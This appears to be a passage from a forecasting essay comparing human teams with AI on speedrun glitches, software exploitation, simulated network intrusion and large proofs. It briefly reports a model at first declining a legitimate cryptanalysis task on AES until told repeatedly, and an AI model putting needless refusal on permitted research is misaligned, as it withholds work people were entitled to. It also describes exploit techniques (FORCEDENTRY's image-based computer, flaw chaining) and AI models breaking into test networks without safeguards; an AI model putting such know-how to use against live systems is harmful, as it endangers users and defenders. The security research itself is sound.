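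2. Finishing the Minus World unlocks a harder version of the game, in which beetles replace some of the other enemies. A beetle turns to face the player when it lands. The player starts again as Luigi, Mario's brother, and leads a beetle to Bowser.
3. The beetle leaves only one free place in the game's list of active enemies, but Bowser needs two. The game looks for a second place, runs past the end of the list and overwrites the first zero it finds. The second time this happens, the zero is the number that records whether Luigi is standing, jumping or climbing.
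4. The game uses that number to choose its next routine. The new value is outside the normal range and sends the processor to the graphics chip, where there is no program. What the processor reads there depends on the height of a nearby squid. At the right height, it reads an instruction that changes one byte of the game's own code, in the routine for mushrooms and other power-ups.
5. The player resets the game, goes to level 3-1 and releases a mushroom. When the mushroom finishes rising, the altered routine sends the processor to the part of memory that holds the controller inputs, and it carries out the button presses as instructions. Twelve frames of presses are enough to tell the game that it is in the last world and should show the ending.

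Threecreepio spent much of April to October 2025 trying arrangements of enemies and giving up, then began working with several other players at Christmas. The idea of using the beetle came up in a conversation with one of them, Kosmic. Another, OnehundredthCoin, heard Kosmic say during a livestream that code execution was very close but not possible. By luck, OnehundredthCoin had just been studying what the processor reads from that part of the graphics chip, to help people write better emulators. OnehundredthCoin tested all 256 values that the processor could read there and found about twenty that might be useful, and threecreepio checked what each would do. Simplistic6502 noticed that playing as Luigi would move the change by one byte. Fifteen minutes after testing that version, threecreepio had full control of the game.

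This is specialisation and best-of-n working together, with a test available at almost every step. The test was not perfect, because popular emulators imitated this part of the graphics chip slightly wrongly, as OnehundredthCoin had found. On a real console, the result depends on how the clocks of two chips happen to line up at power-on. The team made the run work on real hardware at least three times, but not reliably. If an AI finds an exploit in a simulated system, the forecaster should ask how closely the simulation matches the real system.

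The run is also slower than the ordinary TAS, so the archive's judge accepted it in a separate class. A record curve for the fastest completion would omit this run, although few results are more useful for forecasting what teams can do. The discovery shows that a simple, heavily studied program can contain an undiscovered way to take complete control of it. So the lack of a known exploit after decades of ordinary use, or even expert study, is weak evidence that none exists.

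### Why these routes exist

Gwern's essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* offers a general explanation. A player sees walls, speed limits and levels in a fixed order, but the console contains only bits and memory locations. A wall is just a set of instructions that usually stop Mario from moving past certain coordinates. A speedrunner ignores the wall and asks what those instructions will do with unusual numbers. The essay describes the same habit in burglars who cut through plasterboard next to a locked door, and in stage magicians who exploit the audience's assumption that it is watching a single object.

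It argues that such backdoors must exist unless someone carefully engineers them away, because the properties people rely on don't exist at the lower level. A bit can't express "permission" any more than an atom can have a smell. Parallel universes illustrate this. The game never enforces players' assumption that Mario can be in only one place at a time. It stores his position in one form and checks it in another, and the two forms agree only inside the level.

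The claim that shortcuts "must exist" goes a little too far. The argument shows that nothing automatically prevents a shortcut, but not that a useful one exists and can be reached. The Super Mario Bros. team had dozens of near misses in which an enemy stood slightly too far away or a promising path ended in a crash. If the game had stored a few values in a different order, the final route might not have worked either. The essay gives a forecaster good reason to expect some unintended routes in any complicated system, but no way to predict how many there are or what they allow.

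It also suggests that experts can miss them because people who know a system well have more assumptions to unlearn. Evolutionary programs and other blind searches start out very badly, but they can only try things and see what happens, so they have no assumptions to mislead them. Threecreepio's confidence that code execution was impossible fits this account, but the team eventually used its unusually deep knowledge of the game and console to prove that belief wrong.

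### Two frames from the best possible time

Super Mario Bros. also provides the most precise comparison between the best live player and the best TAS. *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection* (Walker, 2026) described a record by LeKukie in June, and *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun* (TechSpot, 2026) reported a better one by Niftski in August. Niftski beat that record over Halloween weekend, according to *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (Velasco, 2026).

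| Date in 2026 | Player | Time | Frames behind the TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | LeKukie | 4:54.365 | 6 |
| 14 August | Niftski | 4:54.332 | 4 |
| Halloween weekend | Niftski | 4:54.299 | 2 |

Two frames out of nearly 17,700 is about 0.01 per cent, but tools and teamwork clearly add more to ability than that figure suggests.

One problem is that the task has a minimum finishing time. Mario can run only so fast, so once the best route is settled, more skill can't make him finish sooner, and all sufficiently good players end up near the same time. Some of the remaining differences don't show up in the finishing time. In most levels the game checks only once every 21 frames whether to move on, so a player who is a few frames slow often loses nothing. LeKukie's six lost frames were all in the last level, where every lost frame adds to the finishing time.

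Live players have also learned from TASes, so their times are not an independent baseline. In 2018 the TAS maker HappyLee showed that Mario could pass through a row of blocks in one level and save a few frames. The community assumed that no human would ever manage a full, perfect version of the level, but Kotaku later reported that a player had done it. The live record now measures how well one person can copy a route that the tool-using community found. Cook and colleagues note that speedrunners at first considered many Super Mario Bros. tricks possible only in a TAS.

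By copying a TAS, live players can match its time but not beat it. If a live player ever did beat the best TAS, someone could record the same inputs as a new TAS. Only a faster route can lower the best time, and TechSpot considers finding one possible but perhaps wishful thinking.

If an AI played Super Mario Bros. perfectly, it would beat the best person by only two frames, and we couldn't tell from its time whether it was slightly or enormously better. Forecasters should look for tasks with more room to outperform the best people. For example, Karnofsky links to a tool-assisted speedrun that finishes four Mega Man games at once with a single sequence of button presses. It takes 39 minutes, less time than a normal person would need to finish any one of them. On tasks that do have a limit on performance, the effort needed to reach a given score is more informative than the score itself.

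Live and tool-assisted times are comparable only if they follow the same timing rules. NJ4536 and Zawie (2026), in *NJ4536 & Zawie's NES Super Mario Bros. "AISSON RTA Rules Any%"*, list one run as 4:38.92 under the rules for live play and 5:36.778 under the archive's rules for TASes. Comparing a live time from one list with a TAS time from the other could therefore introduce an error of nearly a minute.

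### Knowledge from outside the game

The objection that glitches depend on knowledge from outside the game fits the Super Mario Bros. discovery well. Threecreepio's team had a readable listing of the program and knew how the console's chips behave, and Mario could not have learned any of this by running and jumping. According to the objection, an AI acting in the physical world could not exploit it the way speedrunners exploit a game, because the AI has no listing of the laws of nature to consult.

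Good examples also support the reply that programs can find exploits from inside the game. In 2018, researchers at the University of Freiburg had an evolutionary program play the Atari game Q*bert. With only the screen and the score as input, it found a bug that earned nearly a million points.

In another example, Cook and colleagues used a program to rediscover a known glitch in the game Celeste Classic. Spikes in the game kill the player's character only if it is moving towards them, so a skilled player can pass through them from below, touch the floor and jump away. The program generated random inputs, replayed them and scored the results, and it found this trick after a short series of runs. The test was easy because the program played a practice level designed to teach the jump. The researchers also point out that rediscovering a known glitch is not the same as hunting for new ones.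 To look for a new glitch, they would have to stop the program from reusing the old one, which is difficult because the same trick can appear with different timing or with useless inputs mixed in.

Blind search works well when an exploit takes only a few steps and the score rises along the way. The code execution in Super Mario Bros. takes many steps, and most of them bring no reward until the last one works. A controller with eight buttons allows 256 combinations per frame, so the final twelve frames of button presses alone have 256¹², or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible sequences. More than one of them would work, but no program could find one by chance in a reasonable time, whereas a person who knows the processor's instructions can write one. So the objection is right about the longest and most impressive glitches, and the reply is right about short ones. Accidental discovery and expert knowledge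 can also work together, as they did when a casual player ran into a crash and experts then explained it.

A forecast therefore depends largely on whether the AI can get the outside knowledge. It often can when the target is software, because it can read source code, manuals or the finished program. It may also be able to copy the target and return to a saved state after each failure. Speedrunning is a good guide to such cases, but a much poorer one when the AI has to act on a live system, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders, or in the physical world, where it can't return to a saved state.

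Karnofsky takes the analogy further, calling it pretty much perfect for science and comparing glitches to nuclear power and space exploration. He suggests that if people can finish Super Mario 64 without collecting a star, they can probably abandon their bodies someday. Speedrunning resembles science in that patient people build on one another's small discoveries, but it provides little evidence about what physics allows. The walls in a game are rules its designers made and failed to enforce completely, and nobody knows of a similar gap in the laws of nature.

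### What AI has done with the same kinds of task

*SpeedrunBench*, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, tested language models as speedrunners on ten games. In one part, the models watched the screen and chose inputs as the game ran. Three of them reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue, an early milestone. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames (about 44 minutes), GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The record-holding human run, played live without glitches, reached the badge in about 40,435 frames (11 minutes).

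On this evidence, the best model was four times slower than the best person, and so not superhuman. The comparison is harsh because it is between one attempt by a model and the best of many attempts by people. Claude lost much of its time on two occasions when its whole team of Pokémon fainted. A player trying to set a record would start again after an accident like that.

Another part of the test was closer to making a TAS. The models edited a complete list of inputs, replayed it and learned on which frame, if any, it reached the goal. They had 200 turns and did not see the screen. In the first level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario Bros., eleven models started from a slow run of 9,498 frames, and the best of them got it down to 8,412. Eight of the models could also finish the level without a run to start from, and they took between 1,844 and 2,405 frames. When given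 the slow run, they had refined its route instead of looking for a better one. The maker of the Mega Man 2 run, by contrast, went back many stages to redo finished work after spotting a new trick.

The most direct comparison with human TAS makers uses a Super Mario Bros. run that Bisqwit made in 2003. Fujinuma and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which removed three of its 18,834 frames in 200 turns. The archive lists the 2003 run at 5:15.65 and a later one by HappyLee at 4:57.31, a difference of 18 seconds, or roughly a thousand frames. The model therefore found less than half of one per cent of the improvement that people eventually found. In a separate experiment, merging two runs that were already close to optimal saved 26 frames compared with the faster of the two.

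People had years to find those thousand frames, though, and the number of attempts matters a great deal. When Fujinuma and colleagues let models replay a run up to 200 times, an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, came close to the human record on the first level of Super Mario Land. The number of replays affected the results more than the choice of model did. Challenger's 62,095 re-records far outnumber those 200 replays, although each replay covers the whole run and a re-record usually covers only a short piece.

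Prior knowledge seems to matter too. The largest improvement to a starting run was 24.4 per cent in Pokémon but only 5.9 per cent in Tuxemon, a similar game that far fewer people have written about. Fujinuma and colleagues infer that the models had learned about Pokémon from their training data. The tests date from about August 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what AI could do by the end of the year.

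A much narrower AI had already beaten the best human driver in the racing game Trackmania in 2025. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania's untouchable record* describes how a player called Yosh trained a program on the game's first track by rewarding it for driving faster. After hundreds of hours of training, the program drove the track on its own in 23.75 seconds, compared with a human record of 23.79 seconds that had stood for two years.

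Yosh then added tools. One held the car at the best angle for drifting, which the program could not do precisely enough because it chose inputs only twenty times a second. Yosh also trained the program on each section of the track separately, and used a brute-force search to look for oddities the program had missed. The search found a slightly misaligned seam in the road that throws the car into the air early and lets it keep more speed downhill. With this help, the time fell to 23.64 seconds, which people making tool-assisted runs had struggled to match. A human driver has since managed 23.78.

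On this one track, the result fits the definition of mildly superhuman almost exactly, since the system beat every individual but stayed within reach of people with tools. But the program's own learning accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.15 seconds cut from the old record. The rest came from a person combining the program with the methods used to make tool-assisted speedruns. A forecaster who credited the whole margin to the AI would overestimate its contribution nearly fourfold, though the whole margin is the right figure for estimating what people with AI can do.

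AI has gone furthest in a related hobby, decompilation, in which people rebuild a game's source code from the finished program. This used to take teams of volunteers years, and glitch hunters use the results to understand how a game works. The rebuilt code can be checked reliably, because it should compile into a program identical to the original. By October 2026, hobbyists with AI were doing this much faster. That month decomp.dev, a site where volunteers tracked such projects, announced that it would close, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. The longest glitches depend on the kind of outside knowledge that decompilation provides, and AI can now help supply it even for games that no human team has taken apart.

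## Judging the evidence from exploit research

Speedrunners attack programs that nobody is defending. Security researchers look for similar mistakes in phones, browsers and servers, whose makers pay people to remove them first. The researchers' record is therefore a harder test of what a skilled team can do. AI systems did much of the same work in 2026, so a forecaster can also compare what people would have expected from the human record with what those systems did.

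### How security teams find flaws

Much of the search is automatic. In fuzzing, researchers feed a program huge numbers of random or malformed files and watch for crashes, since a crash often means that the program accessed memory it shouldn't have. Fuzzing requires little understanding of the program, but it covers some code much better than other code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains in *The zero-days are numbered* that the best human researchers find what fuzzing misses by reading the source code and reasoning about it. This works well, but it is slow and few people can do it.

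Attackers often need to combine several flaws, which researchers call chaining. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker needs one flaw to take over the page and another to get out of the sandbox. Operating systems also shuffle the positions of code and data in memory, so a flaw that lets an attacker change memory is of little use until a second flaw reveals where things are. Because each flaw in a chain can come from a different specialist, chaining is the kind of staged problem on which Lorge and Solomon's formula predicts a large advantage for groups.

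Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, tests exploits and pays for those that work. Contestants have to break into widely used products through previously unreported flaws, and each attempt either works or fails. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that teams at the May 2026 contest won $1,298,250 for 47 such flaws, an average of about $27,600 per flaw. The top two teams took more than half of the money. The runner-up had five members, and STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) credits four of them jointly with an exploit chain on the first day.

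The prize money is the price paid for the flaws and a poor measure of the effort spent finding them, since it leaves out the work of teams that found nothing. The contest's three-day length also understates the effort, because contestants do most of their searching beforehand. By May 2026 they could also use AI, so the 47 flaws don't cleanly show what people could find with older tools.

### A computer made of drawing commands

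The best-documented example of what a well-funded team can build is FORCEDENTRY, an exploit that NSO Group, which sells spyware to governments, used to take over phones without the owner tapping anything. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group that investigates spyware, found it on a Saudi activist's iPhone. Beer and Groß (2021) analysed it for Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software. They rated it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen, and thought it showed that NSO could match abilities people had believed only a handful of states had.

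The exploit arrived in a message as a file disguised as an animated picture. The phone's software guessed the file's format from its contents rather than its name, so attackers could use any of more than twenty image formats, some of them old and complicated. NSO used a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white pages in office scanners.

JBIG2 saves space by storing the shape of a letter once and redrawing it wherever it appears. If a copy differs slightly from the original, the file can include a correction, which the decoder combines with the picture pixel by pixel using simple rules, such as making a pixel black only if it is black in both images. The decoder Apple used also contained a familiar kind of mistake. It added up a count that could exceed the largest number it could store and wrap around to a small one, so it set aside too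 little memory. NSO used this to remove the limits on where the decoder could draw, so drawing commands could change memory outside the picture.

So far the attack was fairly ordinary. But the phone stores things at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker next has to do calculations. In a browser, the attacker can do them in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, but JBIG2 has no programming language, and its decoder reads through the file only once.

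NSO treated each pixel as a bit. The operations for combining pixels are the same ones that logic gates perform in a processor, and enough gates can calculate anything a computer can. More than 70,000 drawing commands in the file made up a small computer that could add and compare 64-bit numbers and search the phone's memory. The next stage of the attack ran on this computer.

Experts knew that image decoders have flaws and that simple logic gates are enough for computation. They were surprised that someone had combined the two inside a format meant only for compressing scanned pages, and had made the result reliable enough to sell. The exploit is a good example of the argument in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, since "picture" and "program" are categories that people use, and nothing in the phone's memory separates them.

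The case is less useful for predicting what a capable team will do next. NSO's later BLASTPASS exploit also attacked iPhones through a flaw in an obscure image compression format. The researcher who examined it initially guessed that NSO had built another computer out of image features, but that guess was "completely wrong", according to Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025). NSO does not publish how many people built FORCEDENTRY or how long they took, so a forecaster can use the exploit as proof that a team can build such a thing, but not to estimate how far a team exceeds an individual.

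### Old flaws in well-reviewed software

Before 2026, someone who treated these teams as a preview of AI would reasonably have expected that serious flaws remained in software experts had reviewed for years, that finding each flaw would take weeks of scarce expertise, and that defenders would usually have time to fix it. AI did find such flaws, but without needing weeks of scarce expertise for each one, mainly because AI attempts are cheap and thousands of them can run at once. AI also made it much less certain that defenders would have time to fix a flaw.

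*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Anthropic's model to find a security flaw in widely used software. In OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, the model found a 27-year-old mistake that let anyone crash a machine over the network. With no human help after the first request, it also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of certain servers.

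A third flaw was in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed so heavily that they have written papers on how to do it. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into slices and numbers them. One part of the program stored these as 16-bit numbers, which have only 65,536 possible values, and used the last value to mean "empty". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so this never mattered. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice has the same number as "empty", so the program treats an empty position next to it as part of that slice. Super Mario 64's parallel universes come from the same limit on 16-bit numbers. The FFmpeg flaw had survived sixteen years of fuzzing and human review, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

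Mozilla reported the clearest evidence about the kinds of flaw AI finds. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla had seen no type of flaw that people could find and the model could not. It had also seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found. It attributed this to people designing software like Firefox in separate modules that a person can reason about.

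This judgement was made after the fact. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, and nobody had found these 271. Mozilla's observation is also about flaws rather than exploits, and FORCEDENTRY was an astonishing exploit of an ordinary flaw. Still, a forecaster who had studied human discoveries would have known where to look and roughly what would be found. Mozilla warns that this could change if AI writes so much code that people stop understanding it.

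### Thousands of attempts at once

The number and cost of the AI's attempts would have been much harder to predict from human teams. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but that figure is misleading by itself because nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. The whole search also produced several dozen lesser findings.

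Suppose each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding a flaw that serious, a rough guess based on a single success. A human expert with the same chance per attempt, spending one working day on each, would need about four years on average to find one. An outside observer could therefore think the model vastly superior even if it were no better than the expert at any single attempt.

The search also avoided the two problems that weaken best-of-n in human groups. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to concentrate on a different file, so the agents were less likely to repeat one another's ideas. They could check memory errors very reliably with Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. They had earlier used it to check 112 suspected Firefox bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. They had no comparable tool for logic flaws,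 such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because a program with such a flaw does nothing that a tool can recognise as forbidden.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also turned flaws into working exploits within hours, when professional testers said they would have needed weeks. Engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. On a set of known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

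More attempts did not always help. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to exploit any of them because Linux has several layers of defence. It did chain two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which merely make an attack tedious will weaken against AI, while those that put up a hard barrier will remain useful.

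### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into whole networks. It estimated that its first such test, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, would take people 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The institute later reported that a newer version of the model did better.

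The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security, and deliberately left no route in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

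| Network | Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that humans spent five months building the network, not attacking it, although some coverage contrasted those months with the model's five hours.

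Nobody appears to have timed human experts on Zero Energy. The best available substitute is the 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones, which is probably too low because the institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, 20 hours of expert work would cost $2,000, about twelve times GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the model is much cheaper than a person on this task, but can't tell from these figures how much faster it is, since its 15.4 hours is only slightly less than 20.

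The conditions of the test favoured the attacker. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, like that of an attacker who already had a foothold, although they still had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the models' public versions.

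Some of these conditions would have helped a human attacker just as much, so they matter less for comparing AI with people than for predicting attacks on real companies. The lack of defenders matters most for those predictions, because failed attempts on a live system can expose an attacker. AI's ability to make more attempts should therefore give it a smaller advantage on a guarded network than in a search for flaws in software it can copy.

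The institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because more time or better instructions might reveal further ability. It had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer. Another set of tests left the model more room for improvement. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

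### Sixty hours against two years

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, which is a method of proving who sent a message. It was meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years in a US competition to choose new standards.

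Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but they did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice, as the model then did. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew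 HAWK the day after the announcement.

The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several agents worked in parallel. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work. Human groups get the same benefit when their members check one another.

Comparing 60 hours with two years is a poor way to measure relative skill, because the 60 hours are elapsed time for a group of agents, and the two years are the length of a public review in which nobody recorded the reviewers' hours. At the same assumed rate of $100 an hour, $100,000 would pay for 1,000 hours of a specialist's time, or about six months. The AI was cheaper only if a specialist would have needed longer than that. This is plausible but not known, because the reviewers were also examining other candidates.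 So HAWK is good evidence that AI can be fast, but weaker evidence that it is cheap. The simulated network is better evidence of low cost than of speed.

The attack on HAWK was also unusually easy to check. Anthropic released code that runs it from start to finish on HAWK's smallest version, in an expected 3 hours 42 minutes on one large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). A second result in the same project couldn't be tested this way. Mythos Preview spent a week improving an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data, but the attack needs far too much data for anyone to run it. Two researchers had to check the reasoning themselves, which took nearly a month, about four times as long as the model spent on the improvement. They were not cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker.

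The model had first declined to look for an attack on AES, on the grounds that AES had been studied so much that nothing easy was left to find. It made progress only after its supervisor repeatedly told it to look for something difficult and new. An AI trained on experts' writing can apparently pick up their assumptions about what is impossible, similar to threecreepio's assumption that nobody could run new code in Super Mario Bros.

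### Time to fix what others find

Defenders have time to fix a flaw only if whoever finds it tells them. Companies whose products are hacked at Pwn2Own get 90 days before the organisers publish the details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. Apple had no such warning about the FORCEDENTRY exploit. Citizen Lab believes that NSO had been using it since at least February 2021, seven months before Apple fixed the flaw.

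AI has made even the friendly version of this process harder to sustain. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had a backlog of thousands of suspected serious flaws, and software makers had fully fixed fewer than one per cent of what the model had found. The delay was partly deliberate, because people checked each serious report before sending it to avoid flooding the volunteers and companies who maintain the software. The reports were mostly sound, since human reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model to 89 per cent of a sample of 198.

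Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It selected 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. If an exploit takes hours to write instead of weeks, users have much less time to install the update.

Mozilla nevertheless expects defenders to win in the end. An attacker could once spend months looking for a single flaw that the defenders had missed. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find them all first. This argument depends on defenders having the best models before attackers do and enough people to deal with the results. AI can help with that work, since OpenAI's systems drafted patches for the Linux flaws they found.

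How long defenders keep the first advantage depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The AI Security Institute describes the gap between these and the best closed models as preparation time for defenders. The Decoder reported that open models had matched the cyber performance of leading models from four months earlier, although on The Last Ones they were about seven months behind. A browser maker with a full-time security team may be able to fix hundreds of flaws in that time, but a volunteer project that receives several dozen valid reports at once may not be able to address them all.

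## Judging the evidence from large mathematical collaborations

Anyone can check an exploit by running it, but for most of history the only way to check a proof was for another mathematician to read it. This made large collaborations risky, because everyone had to rely on arguments that few people had time to read. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq can now check formalized proofs, so mathematics has a record of how large teams did with and without a good checker.

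### Ways to divide up a proof

The largest of the older collaborations classified the finite simple groups. A group is a set of symmetries, such as all the rotations of a cube. The simple ones don't break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number has no smaller factors other than 1. According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved this in roughly 15,000 pages of articles, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s. They supposed that the list was incomplete and considered the smallest missing group. Every smaller simple group had to be on the list, which severely limited the missing group's possible structures. Different people then ruled out different structures. Daniel Gorenstein drew up a 16-step plan for this work in 1972.

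Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was finished, but one case relied on an incomplete manuscript of about 800 pages. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. Dividing the work into cases had succeeded, but without a checker, a large gap remained in the proof for about twenty years.

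Polymath8 divided its work into stages instead. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70,000,000 of each other. Nobody had proved any finite limit before. The mathematician Terence Tao organised an open online project to lower the number. Zhang's proof had three stages, each producing something that the next one used:

1. Zhang estimated how evenly the primes fall among the possible remainders when one divides them by large numbers.
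2. A further argument turned this estimate into a number, k. Take any pattern of k numbers that meets a simple condition and slide it along the number line. Infinitely often, at least two members of the pattern will land on primes. Zhang's k was 3,500,000.
3. The last stage was to find the narrowest pattern of k numbers that meets the condition. Its width is the limit on the gap between primes.

The condition is that no prime always divides some member of the pattern. For example, 0, 2, 4 fails because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3, but 0, 2, 6 passes. Experts in number theory worked on the first two stages, while people good at programming searched for narrower patterns. Anyone could quickly check a pattern they found. By July 2013 the collaboration had cut k to 632 and the gap to 4,680.

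That November James Maynard, who had recently finished a doctorate, published a different version of the second stage, which gave a gap of 600 without using Zhang's estimate. Tao had found much the same idea independently. Polymath8 adopted Maynard's approach and reached 246 in April 2014, only a 2.4-fold reduction. The project had earlier cut Zhang's number about 15,000-fold, but Zhang had made little effort to keep that number small.

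Tao also started the Equational Theories Project, in September 2024. Its contributors set out to determine, for every ordered pair of laws from a list of 4,694 simple laws of algebra, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, whether anything that obeys the first law must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, questions. A contributor could show that the answer was yes by deriving the second law from the first, or no by giving an example, often a small multiplication table, that obeys the first law and breaks the second. Programs settled the vast majority of the questions within weeks, and people concentrated on the few that remained. The project required proofs in Lean, so its organisers could accept work from strangers without judging how competent they were. By April 2025 every question had a checked answer, and about 37 per cent were yes.

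The Busy Beaver Challenge, which began in 2022, had even more cases to cover. It studied Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Some machines with five internal states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape, and others run forever. BB(5) is the largest number of steps taken by any that stop. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the record requires showing that each of the other machines, about 17 trillion in all, either stops within that many steps or never stops.

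The group, mostly amateurs, cut the list to about 181 million machines by avoiding duplicates. They wrote programs that each recognised one kind of endless behaviour, such as repeating a loop. Thirteen machines fitted none of these kinds, and people dealt with them one by one. In 2024 an anonymous contributor called mxdys combined the results into a single proof in Coq. The Challenge took two years to settle a question that had been open for 35 years, since Marxen and Buntrock's discovery.

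### Who has the new idea

In most of these examples, one or two people supplied the new idea, and many others then improved the numbers, checked the work or worked through individual cases. Zhang worked alone, Maynard and Tao reached their idea independently, and two people found the record-breaking Turing machine.

A lone breakthrough is usually the best of many separate attempts by a whole profession, most of which nobody hears about, so it does not show that people working alone have better ideas than groups. Specialists had been stuck just short of proving a finite limit on prime gaps since 2005, and Zhang was the one who succeeded. In the best-of-n model, n is the number of people who tried.

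The failure of Polymath5, another of the online projects, also supports the pattern. In 2010 its members worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about how evenly any sequence of +1s and −1s can balance. They simplified the problem but could not solve it. In 2015 a reader's comment on Tao's blog suggested a connection with some newer work, and within weeks Tao himself proved the result, using the group's simplification.

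Polymath1 is the best-known counterexample. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of a blog to find an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem concerns a kind of noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If the number of dimensions is large enough, any set containing a fixed fraction of the cells, however small that fraction, must include a complete line. In about five weeks, 27 people wrote roughly 800 substantial comments and found a proof. They were not refining a recent breakthrough, and the main ideas developed in the discussion. But Gowers supplied an initial plan, and everyone already knew that the theorem was true because Furstenberg and Katznelson had proved it by more advanced methods in 1991.

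Polymath14 is a stronger counterexample because nobody knew the answer beforehand. In December 2017 Tao posted a question about ways of measuring length in groups. One participant's computer program found an unexpectedly good bound, and another participant read the output and saw why it worked. Six people had a complete proof in less than a week.

So groups can have new ideas, but both counterexamples involved small groups that could test a suggestion within hours. Lorge and Solomon's formula for staged problems predicts a large advantage for groups in that situation. Other Polymath projects gradually stopped without reaching their goals.

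### Computer-checked proofs in days

AI agents now do much of the checking. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff did the work in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

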